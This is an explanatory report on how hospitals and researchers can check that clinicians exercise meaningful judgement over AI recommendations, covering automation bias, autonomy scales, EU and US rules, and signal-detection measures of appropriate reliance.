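# Verifying That Clinicians Keep Meaningful Judgement Over AI Recommendations

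## How AI advice reaches clinicians and what the rules expect of them

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to produce a prediction, finding, draft or recommendation for use in patient care. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients will deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans and write parts of the medical record. Often a doctor, nurse or other clinician must review or approve the output before it takes effect. Regulators and engineers call this a human in the loop, and they treat it as a safeguard because the software will sometimes be wrong and the clinician should notice.

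The safeguard works only if clinicians exercise meaningful judgement, which means they assess the case themselves and have the knowledge, time, authority and means to change the decision when the AI is wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a broad shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter". It adds that this arrangement depends on people reviewing the AI's output effectively and consistently, which they sometimes fail to do.

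### Three common kinds of tool

A risk score uses data in the electronic health record to estimate one patient's risk. A typical example is a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis needs early treatment, so some hospitals run software that checks vital signs and laboratory results through the day and alerts staff when the estimated risk passes a threshold. The clinician sees a number or a coloured flag, sometimes with the measurements that contributed most to it.

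*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an image reader that looks for prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The software combines the scan with clinical variables and sorts patients by how likely they are to have a significant cancer. Radiologists read the scans of likely cancers and uncertain negatives. Where the software is confident that there is no cancer, its output stands as the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. This kind of triage is attractive because it frees up radiologists' time, and the paper cites a 12.5% cut in their workload. A more cautious hospital could have a radiologist read every scan, with the software's findings alongside.

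Language models, the third kind, produce text. A doctor might type a plan to treat a urinary infection, and the model might comment that the patient's poor kidney function calls for a lower dose. Other products listen to the consultation and draft the note, which the doctor edits and signs. Errors in the draft can be hard to spot, because a symptom the patient never mentioned reads as smoothly as a real one. The doctor has to check the text against memory, but AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on these digital scribes may remember less about the patient than if they had written the note, because people retain information better when they generate it themselves.

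### One recommendation, step by step

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery two days earlier, on a ward that uses a sepsis score. A nurse measures her temperature, pulse and blood pressure and enters them in her record, which also receives her blood results. The software computes the score from these entries. Staff can already change the outcome at this point, because a mistyped temperature or a missing blood test will distort the score, and the person at the bedside has the best chance of noticing the error.

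Her score then crosses the threshold, and an alert appears on the physician's screen. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two ways hospitals can time the AI output. In a sequential workflow, the clinician reviews the case, then sees the output and makes a final decision. In a concurrent workflow, the output is available from the start. Unlike a physician who has already examined the woman, one who first learns of her from the alert has no opinion of her own to compare it with.

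The physician can now follow the advice or override it, which means rejecting or changing the recommendation. She might override it if she finds that the fast pulse comes from pain and nothing else points to infection. Her control is greatest at this point because nothing has yet happened to the patient. If she agrees with the alert, she orders blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics. For a short time afterwards, the pharmacist can query the dose, the nurse can hold the drug and the physician can cancel the order. After the first dose, the physician can stop the course but cannot undo an allergic reaction.

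The value of an override therefore depends on its timing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, argues that human oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and least when developers add it as a nominal final check. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* similarly argues that a nominal power to override gives no effective control once there is no time left to put things right.

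Finally, the hospital's systems store the score, the alert, the response and the order, with their times. Most later research on the ward's use of the tool will have to start from this record, but it contains little about the physician's reasoning. A physician who examined the woman carefully and one who clicked "accept" between two phone calls may leave identical entries.

The sequence also depends on the alert appearing. If the score stays low while the woman is becoming septic, staff have no recommendation to review and must find the problem through ordinary care. Errors are even harder to catch when the prostate software confidently classifies a scan as negative, because the scan never reaches the radiologist who might have seen the tumour.

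### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. For example, a resident near the end of a night shift might sign an AI-drafted discharge plan without opening the latest blood results. AHRQ associates this tendency with time pressure and high workload. It finds it ironic that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, when clinicians may get that relief by reviewing less carefully. The agency also describes automation complacency, the poor monitoring of systems that seldom fail. A more accurate tool can therefore make reviewers less vigilant, so they miss the few errors it still makes.

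Following wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a physician gives antibiotics to a healthy patient because the laboratory mislabelled a blood sample, which raised the sepsis score. Missing something because the AI did not flag it is an error of omission, as when a radiologist misses a small lung tumour that the software left unmarked on an X-ray. Errors of omission are harder to study. An unnecessary course of antibiotics appears in the record the same day, but the tumour may be discovered only a year later, and only if someone goes back to the first X-ray.

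Some failures begin with drift, a change over time in patients, practice, equipment or software that alters how well an AI tool works. For example, a hospital replaces its MRI scanner, and software trained to detect prostate cancer on the old scanner's images starts to miss cancers. The radiologists may still trust the software because it worked well for two years with the old scanner, and there may be no on-screen warning that its performance has dropped.

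### From information to autonomous management

How much a clinician can correct depends on how much the software is allowed to do alone. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a November viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), proposes a five-level scale of this autonomy. The table applies the scale to the woman on the surgical ward, with hypothetical examples in the last column.

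| Level | What the software does | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Interprets it and decides | Charts her temperature and blood results |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends | Decides and places any order | Suggests tests for sepsis |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to run | Authorises that action for that patient | Fills in an antibiotic order that waits for a signature |
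| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within fixed limits | Supervises, without approving each case | Orders a repeat blood test whenever the score passes a threshold |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts it | Oversees the system as a whole | Adjusts fluids and monitoring overnight as her condition changes |

The clinician's role changes at two boundaries. The first, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, is between A1 and A2. Below it, the clinician has to turn advice into an order. At A2, the order already exists and the clinician only has to release it, but Liu and Liu require explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation to do so. The second, the delegation boundary, is between A2 and A3. Past it, the software may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time.

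The hardest requirement in that definition is that authorisation be informed. A physician who signs forty prepared orders without reading them has explicitly authorised each patient's order, so the workflow looks like A2 on paper. In practice the software is making the decisions, as it would at A3, but without the limits and safeguards a hospital would set up if it had knowingly let the system act alone.

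Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task with an action in a particular workflow, not to a product. The prostate software would therefore have two levels, advisory for the scans that radiologists go on to read and delegated for the confident negatives. They propose that each hospital keep an "automation scope of practice", which records what the software may do and under which conditions, and a safety case that ties this authority to evidence from the hospital's own deployment. When the supporting conditions fail, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the software's actions. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that it may be right for a tool to stay at A1 or A2. The scale is still a proposal. Liu and Liu applied it to documented systems and invented scenarios, and they leave it to independent studies to test whether different people would classify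 the same system alike.

For software that acts over hours or days, reviewing every step may be impractical. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes concentrating human review at consequential points. When the patient's condition changes significantly, or the margin for correcting a mistake shrinks, the software's permissions would automatically narrow or lapse until a clinician renewed them. An alert alone would not be enough, because the software could keep acting before anyone read it.

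### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. Medical software counts as high-risk if the Union's Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for devices of class IIa and above. The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, usually the hospital.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and interrupt it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias as a tendency they should remain aware of. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation, report risks and incidents, keep logs, and assign oversight to people with the "necessary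 competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data after sale, and much of that data has to come from hospitals.

Shojaei and colleagues sorted the duties that follow a product's release into ten groups and compared how the AI Act and the older device regulation cover them. They found that the two laws overlap broadly on planning for monitoring and on investigating serious incidents. The requirement for human oversight comes almost entirely from the AI Act, and the device regulation covers it only partially. They also found too little official guidance on how hospitals should carry out human oversight.

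As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties on human oversight (Article 14) and deployers (Article 26) do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both without changing their text. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. Compliance guides written before the change, including Dennstädt and colleagues', still give August 2026. The lawmakers' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

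The same amendment softened and narrowed the duties in ways that matter to hospitals:

- Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. This duty already applies.
- High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive stay outside most of the Act unless their design changes significantly. The exemption follows the model and not the individual unit, so a hospital could buy an image reader in 2029 and owe none of the Act's oversight duties for it, provided that the manufacturer first sold that design in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may bring in public hospitals.
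- By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already protects patients equally well, so that parts of the AI Act can give way. Article 14 is among the provisions open to such limits, and Article 26 is not.

Shojaei and colleagues' comparison suggests that the case for limiting Article 14 on that ground would be weak, since device law has so little on oversight. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would have gone further, exempting AI medical devices from all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and Council instead agreed in May 2026 that the amending law would keep medical devices fully within the Act.

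### What American rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first considers whether software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its approach to some tools that offer a single recommendation.

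Software that reads images fails the first condition, so it is a device. A language model that comments on a treatment plan might pass if it shows the guideline and the patient data behind each comment. Whether a sepsis tool passes depends largely on whether a physician can follow how the score was calculated. The fourth condition concerns what the software lets physicians do, so a tool can meet it by displaying its reasons clearly, even if physicians never read them.

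Some American states are writing their own rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The Office calls the text "not set in stone". Under the draft, an assistive system would take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system would act before review, under an approved written protocol, and an integrated autonomous system would diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. On Liu and Liu's scale, the assistive class would reach up to A2, and the other two classes lie beyond the delegation boundary. The draft is more specific about review than most rules, requiring a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual"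 before it reaches the patient.

Such definitions remain rare. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful, or how oversight should grow as software gains autonomy. Neither the European articles nor the American exclusion sets a share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch. The rules are based on the assumption that review works, but an inspector could confirm that a hospital had trained its reviewers, given them an override button and stored a signature for every case, even if its clinicians accepted every wrong recommendation they saw.

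## What makes a clinician's judgement meaningful

To distinguish clinicians who catch wrong recommendations from those who approve everything, researchers need a definition of meaningful judgement that observation could show a clinician has failed to meet.

### Four conditions

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who argue that involving a clinician is not enough to make oversight meaningful. They say clinicians must also know the system, have time to check its output, have the authority to contest that output and be able to intervene in practice. Other papers cite these four conditions as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

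Knowledge of the system covers what the software is for, which data it uses and where it tends to fail. A sepsis score may count a fast pulse as a warning sign, but beta-blockers, a common class of heart drug, can keep the pulse slow in a patient who is very ill. A physician who knows that the score relies on the pulse will be wary of a low score in a patient who takes them. She also needs the facts of the case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether the reviewer has access to the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. Staff lack the necessary knowledge if they cannot describe any situation in which the tool is unreliable, or if they accept its output just as readily for the kinds of patient on whom it performs badly.

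How long a check takes depends on the output. A radiologist may need less than a minute to look again at one marked spot on a scan, while checking a discharge summary against three weeks of notes could take half an hour. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, argue that clinicians work under constraints that rule out any meaningful questioning of AI output. A hospital could test this by timing a thorough check under calm conditions and comparing that with the time staff actually have. Access logs would also help by showing, for instance, that a physician signed a draft four seconds after opening it and never opened the laboratory results. Speed alone proves little, though, because she may have examined the patient ten minutes earlier.

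AI can also create checking work that nobody has planned for. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64 public Reddit threads about hospital discharge and AI-written records. In the few threads on AI documentation, contributors described faster drafting, but they still had to check sources and correct the text, and some had to reconstruct clinical reasoning that the draft left out. The paper suggests that hospitals may fill the time saved with extra work while the drafts still need checking. This is a hypothesis, because the posts are unverified and the study did not observe any AI tool in use.

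Authority means that a clinician's objection has consequences. Atiku and colleagues do not require every reviewer to make the final decision. The arrangement can still work if a nurse cannot cancel an order but can quickly reach someone who will. Objections may also concern the tool as a whole, and Dennstädt and colleagues advise hospitals to give overseers the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. Authority is missing if recorded objections changed nothing, or if staff cannot say who would act on one.

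A clinician may have full authority but no practical way to use it. A physician might be allowed to cancel an antibiotic order that the software has already sent to the pharmacy, but only by phoning a desk that closes at six. The hospital could test this most directly with a drill that asks her to stop a dummy order during an ordinary shift. If the attempt fails, or takes longer than a real drug would take to reach the patient, she cannot intervene in practice.

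How much of each condition a clinician needs depends on the task. Atiku and colleagues compare one specific checking duty with the capacities of the person responsible for it, so ten minutes may be enough for one document and far too little for another. They count a shortfall only if it makes it harder for the reviewer to detect, correct or escalate a problem, or to justifiably sign off the output. Neither a complaint about workload nor a single AI error is enough to show that oversight has failed.

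### A counterfactual test

Even a clinician who meets all four conditions may approve wrong advice because she is tired, trusts the tool too much or does not bother to look. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, partly cover this gap by holding that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power roughly combines authority with the ability to intervene, and epistemic access corresponds to knowledge. The other two conditions require her to be in control of her own actions and to want to do the job properly.

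Motives are hard to measure, since few clinicians would admit to not wanting to do their job properly. Incentives are easier to observe, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output. A more direct approach is to study the decisions themselves. The working proposal here is to add a fifth condition, a counterfactual test: had the advice been wrong in a way the clinician could detect, would the decision have been different? This is a suggestion for research and not an established standard, and three parts of it need pinning down:

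- **Detectable.** An error counts as detectable if a competent clinician in the same role would find it, given access to the patient, the full record and enough time. If the standard were what a rushed clinician can detect in practice, a hospital could make errors "undetectable" by taking away her time, and she would pass automatically.
- **Different.** The decision has to depend on whether the advice is wrong. Clinicians should therefore reject wrong advice much more often than they reject correct advice.
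- **Because of the clinician.** The change has to come from her own assessment. If a pharmacist notices the wrong dose after the physician has approved it, the patient is safe but the physician has still failed the test.

When a physician approves a correct antibiotic order, nobody can observe what she would have done with an incorrect one. Researchers can only estimate this from many similar cases, using errors that arise naturally or that they insert on purpose. The estimate applies to particular clinicians using a particular tool, and to one kind of error. For example, a radiologist might reject nearly every false alarm but miss most of the tumours that the software leaves unmarked.

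The counterfactual test also doesn't cover errors that no one could detect from an individual case, so a hospital whose clinicians all pass it would still need "systemic" oversight. If a score slightly underestimates risk in one ethnic group, each patient's number may look plausible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of patients. Gaube and colleagues describe systemic oversight as a separate layer in which staff or developers examine combined data over days or weeks.

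### Signatures, confidence and other substitutes

Meaningful judgement is hard to observe, so hospitals and researchers may settle for something easier to record, most obviously a signature. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, point out that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent. Of the 28 reports they reviewed on AI systems related to nursing, 13 described systems that met their definition of agentic (roughly, software that takes several steps towards a goal and adjusts them along the way). Only two of those 13 reports evaluated nurses working with the AI in live care.

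Legal responsibility is no better as evidence that the clinician assessed the patient herself, because the law can hold someone accountable who had little chance of preventing the harm. Lawton and colleagues warn in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that the standard model of AI-supported care may reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the software while leaving her liable for the decision.

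Frequent disagreement with an AI tool isn't enough to show independent judgement, because it can also come from ignoring the tool. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, found that participants usually kept their own answer. They did so in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched to the correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

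Clinicians may also feel in control while software influences them more than they realise. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study, most of the German trainees in general practice said that the decision remained theirs, but three trainees recalled a case in which a language model's answer had come close to swaying them strongly. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patient cases, sometimes with an AI suggestion and an explanation of it. There was no correlation between how useful the doctors said they found the explanations and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

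Clinicians can also doubt a recommendation and still accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional cases each. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones. The study was a small online pilot and did not test whether participants could have diagnosed the cases unaided. Even so, measuring only their trust would have suggested that they could tell good advice from bad, and would not have shown that they accepted half of the bad advice.

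Finally, a clinician can exercise meaningful judgement without being more accurate than the AI. Suppose that software misreads 20 of 1,000 scans, and that a radiologist working alone would misread 50, including five of the software's 20. She can correct the other 15, so she would pass the counterfactual test. But if she also overrode the software on the 45 scans that only she misreads, patients would be worse off. Medical Economics cites evidence of this danger from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human reduced performance on tasks where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. Whether clinicians should remain the final judge in such tasks is a separate dispute.

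### Four hard cases

A radiologist might accept the software's finding on 600 scans in a row, all of them correct. She may have studied each scan closely or just clicked through them, and her record can't show which, because it contains no wrong findings for her to reject. Her constant agreement is therefore compatible with meaningful judgement but isn't evidence of it. Waiting for the software to make mistakes would be slow. If it errs once in 200 scans, it would make about three errors in the next 600, too few to estimate how often she catches them. To find out, the hospital would have to show her wrong findings, under safeguards, and see whether she rejects them.

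Suppose a physician rejects 30% of all recommendations at random. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, he rejects about 30 of those and about 270 of the correct ones. A manager who counts overrides might take him for an independent thinker, and an auditor who looks only at the wrong recommendations would credit him with catching about 30 errors. He fails the test because his decisions do not depend on whether the advice is right.

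Real clinicians are unlikely to be this random, but their overrides may have little to do with the patient. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, found that the intention to override was most strongly associated with alert fatigue, or weariness from too many alerts. The survey measured intentions, not actual overrides, so it cannot show how many good alerts the nurses would have rejected.

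A careful physician who sees only an AI-written summary of a patient's record spends ten minutes on it before approving the amoxicillin that the software recommends. The summary leaves out a severe reaction to penicillin in 2019, and amoxicillin is a penicillin. Nothing on her screen is inconsistent, and more time with the summary would not help. She fails the counterfactual test because a colleague with the full record would have found the reaction. The hospital is at fault because it required her to check the recommendation without giving her the means to do so.

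A link from each statement in the summary to its source would help the physician verify what the summary includes, but she would have to search the full record to find what it omits. Atiku and colleagues add that such links improve oversight only if the reviewer has the expertise, time and authority to use them. A researcher could give physicians access to the full record and see whether they open it and whether they then catch more omissions.

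Correcting an AI error can burden the clinician who spots it. *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care. To override it, she has to document her reasoning, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she overrides the flag and the AI turns out to be right, the patient comes to harm and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

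Suppose a clinician correctly judges that a cyst flagged by an AI does not need a biopsy. If she overrides the flag, her judgement is meaningful, although the hospital is relying on her willingness to accept the legal risk. If she orders the biopsy to protect herself, she has detected the error without correcting it, and the patient is no better off than if she had missed it. Researchers who record only her final decision would then wrongly conclude that she agreed with the AI. They need to ask for her own assessment separately, in a setting where her answer has no legal consequences.

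Her fear of blame has some basis. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 US adults a fictional lawsuit about a cancer patient harmed after chemotherapy. The physician had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, with or against the AI's recommendation. For both doses, participants rated the decision about 0.4 points less reasonable on a seven-point scale when it went against the AI. This difference was modest, and average ratings stayed on the reasonable side of the scale. Among 248 German physicians, the difference was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose.

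Patients may object as well. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a 2025 web experiment, participants imagined receiving lung scan results. Only 47.9% chose to follow a radiologist who judged the finding less serious than the AI did, compared with 63% to 65% in the other groups. The endocrinologist would be in the same position as that radiologist.

Asking clinicians for a written reason when they override the flag is reasonable in itself, since it may make them think again. But accepting the flag requires no explanation, so agreeing is easier. A hospital can measure this imbalance by comparing the time and number of steps needed to accept with those needed to override.

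### What philosophers add

These cases assume that the advice is plainly right or wrong, but clinical decisions are often less clear-cut. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An invented AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without treatment. Guidelines do not settle the question. Pozzi and colleagues examine three responses from the literature and find each of them inadequate as a general rule:

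- **Deference:** the clinician follows the AI because it draws on more data or on many experts' opinions. But Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard that he fears bleeding because of earlier experiences with blood thinners.
- **Overruling:** the human has the final say. Guidelines that take this approach rarely specify when an override is justified, so clinicians may reject reliable advice out of mere distrust.
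- **Second opinion:** another physician resolves the conflict, as Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022. This takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second physician might recommend yet another treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the source of the disagreement. Dr Parker's judgement and the software's recommendation may rest on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence, or different values. Both could even be based on avoiding risk, with the recommendation addressing the risk from the clot and Dr Parker's judgement the risk of a bleed. Dr Parker might then settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither follows the recommendation nor rejects it. This would be a thoughtful use of advice, but a log that offers only "accept" and "override" would misrepresent it.

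They also warn that agreement can mislead. Following Rosenbacke and colleagues, they use "false confirmation" for cases where the clinician and the AI make the same wrong call and the clinician becomes more confident because the software agrees. Studies that examine only disagreements would miss these cases.

According to an earlier account, such a conflict is a "meaningful disagreement" only if neither side has made an obvious error. This excludes physicians' mistakes, such as misreading a patient's file, and software malfunctions, such as misreading an image. The physician must also be able to understand how the software's suggestion came about. She keeps the final decision because she bears moral responsibility for it, but she should have reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion. One risk, on this account, is that once such software is part of diagnosis, physicians may let it go first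 and adjust their own diagnosis to avoid a conflict.

The two accounts differ most on how much the physician must understand about the software. Pozzi and colleagues are more doubtful about explanations, which may give a false sense of justification. They suggest that evidence of a system's reliability can also help a clinician decide whether to believe it. The finding about intensive care doctors partly supports their caution, since the explanations doctors called useful were not necessarily the ones that influenced them.

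Both accounts draw on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. In its best-known version, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control requires "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the whole system, people and software together, responds to the relevant human reasons, such as a patient's fear of bleeding. Tracing means that the system's outcomes lead back to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Meaningful human control is broader than meaningful judgement, because a hospital might keep control of a tool by strictly limiting what it can do, even if no clinician reviews each case.

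For research, the main lesson is that the counterfactual test works only where independent experts can agree that the advice was wrong, as with the missed penicillin reaction. Dr Parker's case has no agreed answer, so researchers would need other evidence, such as whether physicians can give reasons specific to the patient and whether their decisions change when those reasons change.

### Measuring each condition

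The table gives one possible measure for each condition. Researchers would have to set the thresholds, such as how many errors clinicians must catch, separately for each task and its risks.

| Condition | Possible measure | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Questions about the tool's known weaknesses, and a record of which patient information reviewers can open | Staff cannot say when the tool is unreliable, or see only its own summary |
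| Time | Time needed for a thorough check, compared with the time available on a normal shift | The check takes longer than the workflow allows |
| Authority | Share of justified objections that lead to a change, including those passed to a senior colleague | Staff raise valid objections and nothing happens |
| Ability to intervene | Success and speed in stopping a dummy order, and the extra steps needed to override | The order cannot be stopped in time, or overriding is much harder than accepting |
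| Counterfactual test | Catch rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians detect and correct, alongside the share of correct ones they reject | Clinicians reject wrong advice no more often than correct advice, or notice errors without changing the decision |

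## Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Hospitals usually record whether clinicians accepted or overrode each recommendation, which is enough to calculate an override rate. To use these records as evidence of judgement, researchers also need to know whether each recommendation was right and, for many questions, what the clinician thought before seeing it.

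### Two clinicians with the same override rate

Suppose two clinicians each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 40. Clinician A rejects 36 wrong recommendations and four right ones, while Clinician B rejects two wrong ones and 38 right ones. Both have an override rate of 4%, but A's catch rate is 72% (36 of 50) and B's is 4% (two of 50).

A accepts 14 wrong recommendations and rejects four right ones, so 18 of the 1,000 final decisions are wrong. B accepts 48 wrong ones and rejects 38 right ones, for a total of 86 errors. The AI alone would have made 50, so B's patients would have been better off without B's review.

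Each justified override removes an error and each unjustified one adds one, so overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are justified. The justified share is 90% for A and 5% for B, and 5% is what overriding 40 recommendations at random would achieve. Forty overrides could leave anywhere from 10 to 90 errors, and the override rate doesn't show where in that range a clinician falls. Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous, since a rise from 4% to 7% could mean that the software has got worse, that clinicians have become more alert or that they are tired of it.

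These totals are based on the assumption that every correct rejection leads to the right decision and every mistaken rejection to a wrong one. This is always true for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, but it may not be when there are several options. If A rejected 36 unsuitable antibiotics but replaced nine of them with other unsuitable drugs, A's total would rise from 18 errors to 27. Researchers therefore need to record what the clinician did after clicking "override". Every error also counts equally in these totals, although missing sepsis is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

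### Sensitivity and response bias

A clinician could catch more AI errors just by rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates this willingness to reject advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI output. Sensitivity is how well they can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

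Researchers calculate both from the catch rate, H, and the false-rejection rate, F, which is the share of right recommendations that the clinician rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is d′, and a value of 0 means the clinician rejects right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias is c, and a higher value means more reluctance to override. The table adds clinician C, who is as sensitive as A but more willing to override.

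| Clinician | Overrides | Wrong advice rejected (of 50) | Right advice rejected (of 950) | Final errors | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 (72%) | 4 (0.4%) | 18 | 3.22 | 1.03 |
| B | 40 | 2 (4%) | 38 (4%) | 86 | 0 | 1.75 |
| C | 70 | 45 (90%) | 25 (2.6%) | 30 | 3.22 | 0.33 |

C makes more errors than A in total but accepts only five wrong recommendations, while A accepts 14. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, C is the safer reviewer. A and C differ more in caution than in skill, and a hospital could narrow the difference by telling staff how cautious to be. Telling B to override more often would only produce more random rejections.

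The best threshold for overriding the AI depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and accepting wrong advice is as harmful as overriding right advice. By the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a clinician should then override only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as overriding right advice, the ratio falls to 1.9. A hospital therefore cannot set one target override rate for all its tools.

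These measures are unreliable when they are based on few cases. A clinician who catches all five of five errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of six, or 92%. *Interacting with fallible AI* combines this correction with a Bayesian model, which accounts for the greater uncertainty about whichever type of advice is rarer. Even A's 36 catches out of 50 are compatible with a true catch rate from about 58% to 83%, so monitoring programmes need to plan their sample sizes carefully. Sensitivity also depends on how obvious the errors are, so comparisons between clinicians are fair only if they face a similar mix of obvious and subtle errors.

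Real clinicians can fall well short of A. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). Pooled across all participants, these rates give a d′ of about 1. This figure is rough because the analysis counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

Separating the two measures also changes how to interpret attempts to improve reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of data, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the experiment found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. The pattern fits a greater willingness to follow advice, which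 improves the overall score whenever most of the advice is right. Conversely, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two interfaces can produce the same accuracy and agreement with the AI while changing how much evidence people demand.

### The clinician's first answer

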